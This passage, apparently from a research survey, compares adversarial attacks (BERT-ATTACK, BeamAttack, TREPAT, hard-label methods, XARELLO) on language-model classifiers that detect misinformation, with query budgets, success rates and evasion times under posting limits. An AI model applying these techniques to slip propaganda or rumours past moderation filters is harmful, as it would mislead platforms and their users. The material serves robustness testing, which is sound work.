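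Rumour threads are fairly long too, but BERT-ATTACK succeeded on only 62% of them. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread carries some sign of its credibility, so the attacker has to alter many posts. BERT's suggestions are also worse for tweets, which are far from the well-formed text it was trained on. BLEURT has trouble with this irregular language as well, and they advise caution about the low semantic scores on this task.

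Rumours are hard to attack only in the untargeted setting. In the targeted setting, where attacks started from rumours that the classifier had correctly flagged, the best score against BERT rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and the number of queries used to reach it fell from 4,425 to 174. BERT-ATTACK got every flagged rumour past Gemma 7B, using 202 queries on average. Targeted attacks were also easier than untargeted ones on propaganda for three of the four classifiers, but they were harder on fact checking for all four and on news for three.

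Class balance may explain some of this. Most of the rumour and propaganda texts are credible, so a classifier trained on them may favour that label and stop flagging a text after a small change. Whatever the reason, getting a blocked rumour past a filter would be much easier than the untargeted results suggest.

### Are larger models easier to fool?

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that modern large language models are often more vulnerable than smaller, older ones, with attacks on Gemma "up to 27% more successful" than attacks on BERT. The figure comes from targeted attacks on fact checking, where the best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT. The best targeted scores for all four victims give a more mixed picture:

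| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Gemma 7B was more vulnerable than BERT on three tasks, though only slightly on propaganda and rumours. It was far more robust on news, where the best attack needed 2,313 queries per article, compared with 754 for BERT. The smallest model, the BiLSTM, was the most vulnerable on every task, so the results don't show that vulnerability grows with model size.

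The 27% also depends on a single attack method, BERT-ATTACK, which produced both the 0.52 and the 0.41 in the full results that Przybyła and colleagues published. Five of the other seven methods did worse against Gemma 7B than against BERT on the same task. Genetic fell from 0.39 to 0.34, and PWWS from 0.31 to 0.24. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, dropped the most, from 0.22 to 0.02. In the untargeted setting it fell from 0.44 against BERT to 0.04 against Gemma 7B. A platform worried mainly about deliberate misspellings would have good reason to prefer the larger model.

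Six of the eight methods scored higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT on rumours. The evidence that Gemma is more vulnerable is therefore more consistent there, but it comes from fewer than 140 texts.

BERT and Gemma differ in design, training text and fine-tuning method as well as size, and any of these differences could affect robustness. Przybyła and colleagues adjusted all of BERT's parameters for each task, but to save computation they trained only a small set of added parameters for Gemma and stored the model's numbers less precisely. Comparing the two Gemma models better isolates the effect of size. The larger one was slightly more vulnerable on fact checking and rumours, slightly less vulnerable on propaganda and much less vulnerable on news.

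Later studies of other tasks also find that a classifier's size is a poor guide to its robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared classifiers of different sizes within two model families, using an attack with access to the model's parameters. Larger classifiers were not reliably more robust, and on one task size made no difference. They did usually take more computing to attack, even relative to the computing used to train them. That advantage would matter little to a platform, which has to pay to run the classifier.

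*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applied BAE and DeepWordBug to models answering exam-style questions. Under BAE, smaller models often matched or outperformed larger ones from the same family. DeepWordBug had little effect on any of them, consistent with its poor results against Gemma.

*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested newer models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, as victims on four tasks, including fake news, but did not isolate the effect of model size. In the main experiments, each model attacked itself, so a difference between their results could come from a weaker victim or a stronger attacker.

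*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, which judged the truth of news articles without any training on the task. When the articles were restyled, its accuracy fell from 74% to 33% on one dataset and from 87% to 37% on another. The rewrites were ready-made and involved no search or queries. The study does not rule out that text in such an unusual style would lower the model's accuracy on any task, not just judging truth. Llama-3-8B is also much weaker than the best models available in late 2026, so the result is little evidence of how a filter built on one of those would perform.

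BERT is old but still a relevant victim model. According to *RADAR* (2026), modern fake-news detectors are typically classifiers of the same general kind, because these are efficient and separate the classes well. They also remain brittle against small changes in wording.

### The 2024 competition

BODEGA's eight methods were all published by 2020. To test newer ones, the organisers of CheckThat!, an annual series of contests on detecting misinformation, ran a competition called InCrediblAE. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Six teams attacked classifiers on the four BODEGA tasks and a new one, which was to decide whether a tweet supports a known false claim about COVID-19. The target classifiers were the BiLSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model that the organisers had trained to resist attacks and revealed only a week before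 the deadline.

The teams could see the victim classifiers' scores and make unlimited queries, but had to report how many they used. The ranking used the mean BODEGA score across all 15 combinations of task and victim classifier. The last column shows the mean number of queries per news article in attacks on BERT.

| Team or method | Main approach | Average score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Several word-replacement methods combined | 0.7458 | Not reported |
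| TextTrojaners | Word replacement with beam search | 0.7074 | 4,328 |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters and split words | 0.4859 | 224 |
| Palöri | Word replacement | 0.4776 | 502 |
| BERT-ATTACK | For reference | 0.4261 | 648 |
| MMU_NLP | Word and character replacement | 0.3848 | 807 |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.3507 | 245 |
| DeepWordBug | For reference | 0.2682 | 396 |

OpenFact's method falls back on a second attack when the first fails. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) also changes how BERT-ATTACK ranks words. The original ranks them by how much the classifier's score drops when each word is hidden. OpenFact's version tries 36 replacements for every word and ranks the words by the best result. This measures the effect of replacing a word directly, but the ranking alone would take about 11,300 queries on a news article of average length.

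They had first tried a simpler change, doubling the number of replacements BERT-ATTACK considers and accepting less likely ones. Against BERT on propaganda, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.49 and the number of queries from 80 to 114. Against RoBERTa on news, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.42 and the number of queries from 1,744 to 2,689. In both cases, the number of queries increased by a much larger percentage than the score.

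The two leading teams improved on BERT-ATTACK partly by fooling the classifiers more often. On rumours against BERT, for example, the success rate rose from 44% to about 80%. On news, BERT-ATTACK already fooled the BiLSTM on 98% of the articles, so TextTrojaners raised the score from 0.64 to 0.91 almost entirely through semantic similarity, which rose from 0.66 to 0.91. BERT-ATTACK and TextTrojaners both changed only about 1% of the characters there. Word choice alone seems unlikely to make so large a difference in meaning, so some of the gain may reflect how BLEURT handles the texts. People who compared a sample of the fact-checking rewrites with their originals ranked the teams quite differently, with the two leaders near the bottom.

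TextTrojaners also used far more queries than the earlier methods. On rumours, they needed an average of 3,832 per text against the BiLSTM, 10,619 against BERT and 15,458 against RoBERTa. BERT-ATTACK had used fewer than 1,000 against each of these classifiers. At the 50 posts a day that X allows an unverified account, 15,458 attempts would take more than ten months.

Some attacks did well with fewer queries. TurQUaz replaced letters with homoglyphs (look-alike characters) and put spaces inside words. It fooled the BiLSTM on every news article with an average of 68 queries, and all three classifiers on every fact-checking text with between 39 and 91. SINAI came last overall but had the best score on fact checking against BERT, 0.82, using only homoglyphs. Replacing almost any word in a short factual claim can change its meaning, but replacing a letter with a homoglyph leaves the claim as readable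 as before.

### BeamAttack

The TextTrojaners entry was a version of BeamAttack, and Fazla and colleagues later analysed it in more detail. A greedy search keeps only the best version of the text at each step. If changing word A lowers the classifier's score most, but only changing B and C together would alter its decision, a greedy search changes A and may never test B and C without it. A beam search keeps the k best versions at each step and tries b possible changes to each, so a version with only B changed may be kept long enough for C to be changed too. Each step takes up to k × b queries.

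BeamAttack takes its replacement words from RoBERTa and can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. It continues until it has found several successful rewrites, then returns the one that BLEURT rates closest to the original. Some of its high BODEGA score may come from this selection step, because BLEURT also supplies the semantic part of that score.

It succeeded on 97% of the texts across five tasks and three victim classifiers. The most common successful rewrite changed a single word. Its BODEGA scores were higher than BERT-ATTACK's in every case, but OpenFact's were slightly better on four of the five tasks against BERT.

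Fazla and colleagues also measured what a wider search achieves. They attacked RoBERTa with 30 propaganda texts and varied k, setting b to the same value:

| Versions kept (k) | Success rate | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 0.44 | 531 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.47 | 1,334 |
| 60 | 100% | 0.53 | 7,152 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.55 | 16,500 |

The attack already succeeded every time with k = 20. The other 15,000 or so queries only made the rewrites more similar to the originals. An attacker who only wanted to get past the filter could stop far earlier, so the highest query counts in these studies exceed what evasion requires.

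Another experiment replaced the usual word ranking with LIME, a tool that explains a classifier's decision by testing many altered copies of a text. On fact checking against BERT, this improved the score from 0.78 to 0.80 but raised the number of queries from 733 to 5,520. On rumours, it used more queries and did worse.

The search picks whichever word moves the classifier's score most, and sometimes that word makes no sense. For example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The words "advertisement" and "facts" each appeared in about 500 rewrites, perhaps because the classifiers had learned to associate them with one of the labels. Such rewrites help find a classifier's weak spots, but a propagandist could not publish many of these rewrites.

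### What the attackers could see and edit

All these methods except SCPN's paraphrasing rely on score access. With label-only access, BERT-ATTACK's ranking stage would be of little use, because hiding one word of a strongly flagged sentence would usually leave the label unchanged, so most words would tie for importance. The query counts therefore cannot be applied directly to a platform that shows authors only whether it accepted their post.

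The attackers could also edit the evidence in fact checking and other users' replies in rumour threads. In one successful example, BERT-ATTACK left the claim "Sabbir Khan directed a movie" unchanged but replaced a comma in the evidence with a question mark, and the classifier changed its decision. A real attacker would have to edit the Wikipedia page, and the edit would have to last until the system read it. They would also gain little, because the claim was true and the classifier had accepted it.

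The simulated attacks could reword other users' posts in a rumour thread, whereas a real attacker with several accounts could add replies but not change those posts. BODEGA reports one score for the whole input, so its results for these two tasks do not separate what an author could achieve alone from what would require changing other people's text.

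## Simulated attacks with a query limit

Most of BODEGA's attack methods use a large share of their queries to find where to edit, so a query limit can stop them before they have changed anything. Przybyła and colleagues measured the effect of such a limit in a study presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. They reused BODEGA's four tasks and four victim classifiers but limited each attack to 50 queries per text.

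### The cost of ranking words

Word-importance ranking takes one query per word, and the attacker has to finish it before trying any replacements. Przybyła and colleagues put the average news article at 709 words, so a full ranking would take 709 queries. The actual number seems to be lower. In the earlier experiments without a limit, BERT-ATTACK needed only 488 queries per article for its whole attack on the BiLSTM, and DeepWordBug, which does little besides ranking, used between 386 and 396 against every victim classifier. This may be because the classifiers process only the beginning of a long article. Even so, ranking takes several hundred queries, so an attacker limited to 50 would run out long before finishing it.

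On news, BERT-ATTACK therefore scored exactly 0 against all four victims. BeamAttack, which also begins with a ranking, scored 0 as well. The table shows how the limit affected BERT-ATTACK when the victim was BERT.

| Task | Average words per text | Success without a limit | Mean queries without a limit | Success with 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 709 | 96% | 648 | 0% |
| Rumours | 320 | 44% | 774 | 5% |
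| Fact checking | 41 | 77% | 147 | 31% |
| Propaganda | 24 | 70% | 80 | 35% |

News was the easiest of the four tasks for this attack without a query limit, but the hardest with a limit of 50 queries. Long texts offer many places to make a change, but this doesn't help an attacker with too few queries to find the weak ones.

Przybyła and colleagues also tested F-BERT-ATTACK, a variant of BERT-ATTACK that skips the ranking and edits words in random order, so it can try a replacement with its first query. It fooled BERT on 11% of the news articles and Gemma 2B on 28%. On propaganda it did as well against BERT as the original method, but on fact checking its success rate against BERT was 17%, compared with 31% for the original. Ranking a 41-word text leaves only about nine of the 50 queries for replacements, and nine attempts in well-chosen places evidently worked better than 50 in random ones.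 Ranking is therefore useful as long as the query limit allows the attacker to finish it.

### Query counts in days

Platforms limit posts by the day, so a query count is easier to judge as a length of time. Fazla and colleagues list the mean query counts for attacks on BERT with no query limit. The table converts these counts to lengths of time, using the estimated range of 10 to 100 posts a day.

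| Attack | Mean queries | Days at 10 posts a day | Days at 100 posts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, propaganda | 27 | 3 | Less than 1 |
| BERT-ATTACK, propaganda | 80 | 8 | Less than 1 |
| BERT-ATTACK, news | 648 | 65 | 6 |
| BeamAttack, propaganda | 1,373 | 137 | 14 |
| BeamAttack, news | 4,328 | 433 | 43 |
| BeamAttack, rumours | 10,619 | 1,062 | 106 |

BeamAttack would need almost three years to reword one rumour at the lower rate and more than three months at the higher rate, and few rumours stay topical for that long. BERT-ATTACK is a realistic threat for propaganda, because it could get a sentence past the classifier in a week at the lower rate or a day at the higher rate.

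An attack's average number of queries doesn't show how often it would succeed within a query limit, so researchers have to run the attack under that limit to find out. BERT-ATTACK averaged 80 queries per propaganda sentence, yet with a limit of 50 it still fooled BERT on half as many sentences as it did with no limit. Easy texts take few queries, and a minority of difficult ones raise the average.

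### How TREPAT works

Przybyła and colleagues designed a new method, TREPAT, for attacks with few queries. It skips the ranking and gets its ideas for edits from a language model that runs on the attacker's own computer, which costs no queries. It has four stages:

1. **Splitting.** TREPAT cuts the text into sentences and cuts long sentences at commas, dashes and similar marks. Small language models tend to leave out important parts when they rephrase a long passage, but very short pieces give them too little context.
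2. **Rephrasing.** The language model writes several new versions of each piece.
3. **Separating the edits.** TREPAT compares each new version with the original and breaks the difference into separate edits.
4. **Combining the edits.** A beam search applies the edits to the original text, one after another, until the victim classifier changes its decision.

The third stage is there because a whole rephrasing usually changes much more than it needs to. In the example that Przybyła and colleagues give, the original sentence is "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." The language model turned it into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." TREPAT finds three edits in this:

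- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease".

It finds them with the Wagner-Fischer algorithm, which computes the Levenshtein distance, as in BODEGA's character score, but between words instead of characters. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the new version, then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

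where c is 0 if word i of the original and word j of the new version are the same, and 1 if they differ. The three terms correspond to deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The algorithm fills in a table of these values from the beginning of both sentences, then traces the cheapest route back to see which operations it used. For the food-prices sentence the distance is 6, made up of five replacements and one deletion ("is resulting in" loses a word). TREPAT merges neighbouring operations, which leaves the three edits above. Two of them cover several words at once, which a method that swaps single words can't do.

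TREPAT then discards edits that only add or only delete words. Such edits often appear when the language model has moved a phrase, and applying only the addition or only the deletion would damage the meaning. TREPAT also discards edits that replace more than two-thirds of a piece or a third of the whole text.

Each remaining edit can be applied or left out, so the three food-prices edits give seven possible rewrites. Twenty edits that don't overlap would give about a million, too many to test. The beam search therefore keeps only the five versions that lowered the victim's score most and tries further edits on those. Each version it tests uses one query. If the edits run out before the decision changes, the language model rephrases the best version so far and the search continues from there.

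Przybyła and colleagues also tested TREPAT-simple, a variant that submits the language model's rephrasings without separating the edits. They call the complete method TREPAT-full.

### Choosing a model and a style

Przybyła and colleagues ran two preliminary experiments to choose how TREPAT would rephrase text. Both used texts kept separate from the final test, so the choices did not give TREPAT an unfair advantage there.

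In the first, they compared six openly available language models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, using 400 texts per task. The models scored similarly regardless of size. Gemma 9B had the best BODEGA score on propaganda (0.25), and Llama 3B narrowly led on fact checking (0.31). The smallest model, Llama 1B, was best on rumours (0.14) and news (0.17). Przybyła and colleagues chose OLMo 7B because its scores were always close to the best and its developers have been unusually open about how they built it. An attacker would need only a model that runs on an ordinary computer.

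The other experiment compared six kinds of instruction, such as asking for a paraphrase, a simpler text, or a more or less formal one. Asking for an informal style gave the highest scores on propaganda, fact checking and news, while asking for a formal style gave the highest score on rumours. On news, the informal style scored 0.18, compared with 0.14 for a plain request to paraphrase. Semantic similarity varied by no more than about a percentage point across the instructions on most tasks.

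An informal style worked best for journalism and encyclopaedia text, and a formal one for tweets. In each case, this was the style furthest from the original. This is consistent with what the classifiers learn. The news classifier, for example, has only writing style as evidence, so changing the style removes some of that evidence.

### Results with 50 queries

The main experiment compared TREPAT with BERT-ATTACK, its random-order variant and BeamAttack on about 400 new texts per task. The table shows each method's BODEGA score against BERT, followed in brackets by its confusion score, the share of texts on which BERT's decision changed.

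| Method | News | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.00 (0%) | 0.23 (35%) | 0.23 (31%) | 0.03 (5%) |
| F-BERT-ATTACK | 0.07 (11%) | 0.23 (35%) | 0.12 (17%) | 0.03 (6%) |
| BeamAttack | 0.00 (0%) | 0.17 (24%) | 0.09 (10%) | 0.03 (4%) |
| TREPAT-simple | 0.26 (30%) | 0.16 (56%) | 0.38 (64%) | 0.10 (17%) |
| TREPAT-full | 0.17 (19%) | 0.23 (39%) | 0.33 (44%) | 0.12 (14%) |

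One of the two TREPAT variants had the best score in 15 of the 16 combinations of four victim classifiers and four tasks, including a tie with BERT-ATTACK on propaganda against BERT. The exception was propaganda against Gemma 7B, where BERT-ATTACK scored 0.25 and TREPAT-full 0.24.

TREPAT-simple changes more decisions than the other variant, but its rewrites of short texts are less similar to the originals. It fooled Gemma 7B on 75% of the propaganda sentences but scored only 0.16, because the rewrites had an average semantic similarity of 0.41 and a character similarity of 0.36. Many of them had probably become different sentences. This problem almost disappears on news, because rephrasing one piece of a long article leaves the rest untouched. The average semantic similarity there was 0.90 against BERT. Human annotators also preferred TREPAT's rewrites to those of the best rival method for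 preserving meaning.

The query limit also changes the comparison between older and newer classifiers. Without a limit, the best attack on fact checking did better against Gemma 7B than against BERT. With 50 queries, TREPAT-simple fooled BERT on 64% of the fact-checking texts and Gemma 7B on 55%, with BODEGA scores of 0.38 and 0.30 respectively. Gemma 7B was also harder to attack than BERT on news, but slightly easier on propaganda and rumours. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on the task, the attack and the query limit, so a platform would have to test the classifiers it is considering under its own limits.

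These results share two weaknesses with BODEGA's earlier ones: the attacks were untargeted, and they could edit evidence and other people's replies. Another weakness, reported by Przybyła and colleagues, is that the language models often use euphemisms in place of crude or sensitive wording, which is common in this kind of text. TREPAT filters out most of these replacements, but that leaves it with fewer edits to try.

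### How far sampling error explains the differences

Each success rate comes from 400 to 416 texts, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different rate. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n texts, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of error for BERT-ATTACK's 35% success rate on 416 propaganda sentences is 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/416) = 0.046, or about 4.6 percentage points either way. Its true success rate on such sentences could easily be 31% or 39%.

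The margin for a difference between two attacks is larger, because both rates are uncertain. For two rates near 35%, it is about 6.5 points if the attacks are independent. These attacks used the same texts, which usually makes the comparison more precise. Calculating how much more precise would require the result for each text, so the margin for independent attacks is the cautious choice.

On propaganda, TREPAT-full fooled BERT on 39% of the sentences and BERT-ATTACK fooled it on 35%, a difference well within the margin of error. On fact checking, TREPAT-full leads BERT-ATTACK by almost 14 points, and TREPAT-simple leads it by even more. The 19-point gap between TREPAT-simple and F-BERT-ATTACK on news is also far too large to be due to sampling error. On rumours, TREPAT-full leads the best of the older methods by 8 points, which exceeds the margin of error of about 4 points.

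On propaganda, a successful rewrite by BERT-ATTACK scores about two-thirds of a point, so a margin of 4.6 percentage points in the success rate corresponds to roughly 0.03 in the BODEGA score. TREPAT's scores on propaganda differ from its nearest rival's by less than 0.02 against every victim classifier, which is within that margin. Its lead on news against Gemma 2B (0.20 to 0.19) is also unconvincing, and F-BERT-ATTACK succeeded on more articles there (28% against 23%). The other 11 leads are larger than sampling error would readily explain.

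TREPAT had a clear advantage in about 11 of the 15 settings where it came first or tied: all of those on fact checking and rumours, and three of the four on news. On single sentences, an attacker with 50 queries would do about as well with a method from 2020 as with TREPAT.

The calculation accounts only for the choice of texts. Retraining the classifiers or generating new rephrasings with the language model could also change the results, and a single run doesn't show by how much.

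### Other limits

In their last experiment, Przybyła and colleagues varied the query limit and averaged the scores over all tasks and victim classifiers. Both TREPAT variants scored clearly higher than the other methods with 10, 50 and 100 queries, and BeamAttack overtook them only at 250.

BeamAttack's design explains much of this. Przybyła and colleagues set it to keep ten versions at each step and try ten changes to each, the lowest values its developers had considered, but after the ranking a single full step can still take 100 queries. When BeamAttack did succeed within 50 queries, its rewrites were very close to the originals in meaning, so its low scores come from running out of queries. Przybyła and colleagues expect that BeamAttack and other older methods could be adapted to work better with few queries. TREPAT's lead shows the advantage of designing an attack for a query limit,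 and it may shrink once other methods are adapted too.

The crossover suggests that a platform that tests robustness with unlimited queries can pick the wrong attack. BeamAttack is close to the strongest known method without a query limit, but with only 50 queries it would have made news classifiers look perfectly safe. TREPAT-simple got past the same classifiers on 23% to 43% of the articles.

### Attacks that see only the decision

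TREPAT needs the victim classifier's scores, because its beam search keeps the versions that lower the score most. Przybyła and colleagues chose this deliberately, though they point out that a user would typically see only that a platform had rejected a post, not that its classifier had rated the post, say, 27% credible. A platform can run TREPAT on its own classifier because it has the scores, but an outsider can't use it directly.

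Other researchers have designed attacks for label-only access, which they call "hard-label" attacks. A rejection doesn't show whether a small change helped, so the attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) first changes enough words to alter the classifier's decision. It then puts original words back to bring the text closer to the boundary between the two decisions. Finally, it searches many versions for the one most similar to the original text that still gets the changed decision.

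Suppose an attacker replaces eight of the 23 words in the "Despite" sentence and the classifier accepts the result. The attacker then restores one of the eight. If the classifier still accepts the sentence, that replacement was unnecessary; otherwise, it has to stay. Either result is useful because the text is now near the point where the classifier's decision changes.

These attacks used to need a great many queries, and recent work tries to make do with fewer. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, based their query budgets on the average number of queries that TextFooler needs for each kind of text. The queries spent on finding the heavily altered starting text count towards the budget. Their method keeps count of which word positions have been involved in successful rewrites. It also rates each candidate on the attacker's own computer for similarity and fluency. The rating is a product,

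π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x)

where A estimates from earlier answers how likely a change at that position is to alter the decision, and Q measures the quality of the candidate x′ compared with the original x. LBA usually spends a query only on candidates that rate well, but it sometimes accepts a weaker one so that it doesn't get stuck. Unlike earlier methods, it can return to a word that it has already changed.

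Guo and colleagues compared LBA with four other label-only attacks and with TextFooler, which had access to the classifier's scores. The table shows results against BERT at the smallest query limits they tried. All five label-only attacks start with the same procedure, so they have the same success rate and differ only in how much of the original wording they restore.

| Texts | Average words | Query budget | Success, label-only attacks | Success, TextFooler with scores | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the other label-only attacks |
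|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 50 | 91% | 14% | 14% | 22–31% |
| News items, by topic | 43 | 100 | 78% | 16% | 14% | 25–39% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 200 | 97% | 32% | 8% | 17–34% |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 400 | 87% | 40% | 4% | 14–23% |

With few queries, label-only attacks succeeded far more often than TextFooler, which also sees the classifier's scores. TextFooler has to rank the words before it can use those scores, whereas a label-only attack can change the decision quickly by replacing words all over the text. At the largest budgets TextFooler narrowed the gap considerably, reaching a 73% success rate on short film reviews with 150 queries. Results for a score-based attack under a tight limit therefore don't set an upper bound on what a label-only attacker could do.

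The high success rates partly reflect how much the attacks change the text. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge whether rewritten reviews were positive or negative. For LBA's rewrites of short reviews, made with 100 queries, the volunteers gave the original label 70% of the time. The language model GPT-4o gave the original label for 66% of LBA's short rewrites at the smallest query budget, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. Many of the short rewrites may therefore have changed the correct label, in which case they are not adversarial examples. The long reviews kept their original label more often, with 91% agreement among the volunteers.

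*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower success rates for some of the same attacks. LeapAttack fooled BERT on 91% of short film reviews in Guo and colleagues' test with 50 queries, and on 38% in Liang and colleagues' test with 100. On Yelp reviews, it succeeded on 97% with 200 queries in the first study and 6% with 100 in the second. The query limits can't explain the difference, since the lower rate on short reviews came with the higher limit. The amount of rewording probably explains it, as LeapAttack's successful rewrites changed about 24% of the words in short reviews in the first study and 5% in the second. Liang and colleagues' own method skips rewrites that change too large a share of the text, and the low figures suggest that they held the other attacks to a similar standard.

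An attacker who sees only the classifier's labels and has 100 queries may rarely succeed on a long text with light editing. None of the eight attacks that Liang and colleagues compared fooled BERT on more than 10% of the Yelp reviews, and the best attack against a Qwen2.5 language model trained for the task succeeded on 4%.

Liang and colleagues also criticise starting from a heavily altered text, because the attacker then uses most of the queries undoing the changes. Their method, PivotAttack, starts from the original. It submits versions with random words masked to find a small set of words that, when left in place, nearly always keeps the classifier's answer the same. It then replaces words in that set. On short film reviews, PivotAttack fooled BERT 47.5% of the time, compared with 41% for the next best attack.

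Neither study used misinformation classifiers. Success rates could be lower against them, since Jin and colleagues found a fake-news classifier harder to fool than topic or sentiment classifiers. The attacks are also poorly suited to platforms, where every accepted query is a published post. An attacker who started from a heavily altered text would publish one clumsy version after another while improving it.

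### Why rejections teach an attacker so little

An author who wants to get a post past a filter would more naturally stop at the first version that gets through, and would learn little from the attempts before it.

Suppose the attacker sees only "accepted" or "rejected" and stops at the first acceptance. If they submit a fifth version, the first four must all have been rejected. They could therefore have written the fifth version before submitting anything, by assuming that the first four would fail. The same reasoning applies to every version, so any strategy amounts to a fixed list of texts submitted in order until one is accepted. An attacker who makes random choices is choosing such a list at random.

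In information theory, an answer with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer that is equally likely to be yes or no carries 1 bit. If each version has a 5% chance of passing, a rejection carries log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, and 25 rejections in a row carry less than 2 bits in total.

If each version has the same probability p of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of T versions passes is

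1 − (1 − p)^T

| Chance per version (p) | 10 queries | 50 queries | 100 queries | 250 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 92% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | Over 99% |

While the result is small, it is close to p × T, so halving the number of attempts helps a platform about as much as halving the chance that each rewrite gets through. Once p reaches 5%, a daily limit of 50 posts offers little protection. At the extreme, *Q-FAKER* (2025) gives the attacker one attempt and no feedback, so success depends only on p.

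Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) partly test the argument in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*. They used a language model to reword true and false political claims, with label-only access and at most ten queries per claim. In the first variant, the model received the same instructions for every attempt and did not use the results of earlier attempts. In the second, another model revised the instructions after each failure, using all earlier attempts. Against three modern fact-checking systems, the first variant succeeded on 20%, 36% and 15% of the claims, and the second on 30%, 40% and 20%.

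Simply trying again therefore produced two-thirds to nine-tenths of the success. The extra 10 points against the first system exceed what sampling error would explain, the 4 against the second do not, and the 5 against the third are borderline. Even the 10-point gain is consistent with the fixed-list argument, because some lists are better than others, and a model that can see its earlier attempts can avoid repeating them. The revisions also used the attacker's own checks of whether a rewrite had kept its meaning and read well, so not all of the gain came from the fact-checking systems' answers.

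Using queries to find the important words also added only a few percentage points to PivotAttack's success rate. When Liang and colleagues replaced its chosen words with random ones, its success rate against a small neural network fell from 17% to 14% on Yelp reviews and from 51% to 46% on short film reviews.

The formula fits less well, because some texts get through more easily than others. If every claim had the same chance on each attempt, Bethany and colleagues' stronger variant would have reached a little under half of its final success against the three modern systems after four attempts. By then it had reached 60% to 75%. Some claims got through almost at once, while others probably never would have. When chances vary like this, putting the average into the formula overestimates the attacker's success. For example, if half of all texts have a 30% chance per attempt and the other half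 have none, ten attempts succeed on 49% of the texts, but the formula gives 80% with the average chance of 15%. Bethany and colleagues estimate that going beyond ten attempts would have added less than 2 points.

The argument also has exceptions, all of them cases in which the attacker gets more than a row of identical rejections:

- **The attacker goes on after an acceptance.** Hard-label attacks do this to improve the wording, and near the boundary either answer is informative.
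- **The platform says more than "rejected".** A score, or a specific enough statement of reasons under EU law, gives the attacker something to build on.
- **The attacker submits texts only to test the filter.** PivotAttack's masked sentences are of this kind. Nobody would want to publish them, so the attacker has no reason to stop when one changes the decision.
- **The attacker has more than one text.** An acceptance ends the work on one post, but it also shows what kind of rewording the classifier lets through, and the attacker can start the next post with that.

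## Attackers who prepare in advance

An attacker who uses only a few queries per text may have done a lot of work beforehand. They can practise on the victim classifier itself or on a surrogate model, a classifier they train as a stand-in and can query as often as they like.

### How XARELLO learns

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, designed an attack method called XARELLO to represent an experienced attacker who keeps targeting the same classifier. They have in mind large organisations such as Russia's Internet Research Agency, which can build up knowledge of a platform's moderation over time. XARELLO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns which actions pay off. Here these terms mean the following:

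- **State:** the current wording of the text, together with the classifier's decision on the original.
- **Action:** replacing one word, or part of a word, with one of 20 candidates that BERT proposes for that position.
- **Reward:** 1 if the classifier changes its decision. Otherwise, the reward is the amount by which the replacement moved the classifier's score in the attacker's favour.

If a replacement lowers the score of a flagged sentence from 0.95 to 0.70, for example, the reward is 0.25. But a replacement may also be useful because it makes the next one more effective. XARELLO therefore trains a neural network, the Q-network, to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then continuing with the best available actions. After an action, it adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to

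r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. Przybyła and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so a reward one step later counts for half as much. If the replacement that earned 0.25 could be followed by one that changes the decision, its value would be 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

In the adaptation phase, XARELLO makes five attempts at each practice text, with up to five replacements per attempt. It chooses replacements at random at first, then increasingly relies on the network's estimates. It goes through all the practice texts 20 times. In the attack phase, the network stops learning, and XARELLO submits the replacements the network rates highest. It makes up to 200 queries for a short text and 1,000 for a long one.

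XARELLO needs access to the classifier's scores during adaptation, because most of the rewards come from small changes in the score. In the attack phase, it needs only the classifier's decision. The network no longer changes in this phase, so the versions of a text that XARELLO produces form a fixed list, which adaptation serves to improve.

### Results against BERT-ATTACK

The table compares the BODEGA scores of XARELLO and BERT-ATTACK, which starts afresh on every text, for untargeted attacks. The mean number of queries per text is in brackets. The counts for XARELLO exclude queries made during the adaptation phase.

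| Task | Method | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | BERT-ATTACK | 0.64 (488) | 0.60 (648) | 0.55 (943) |
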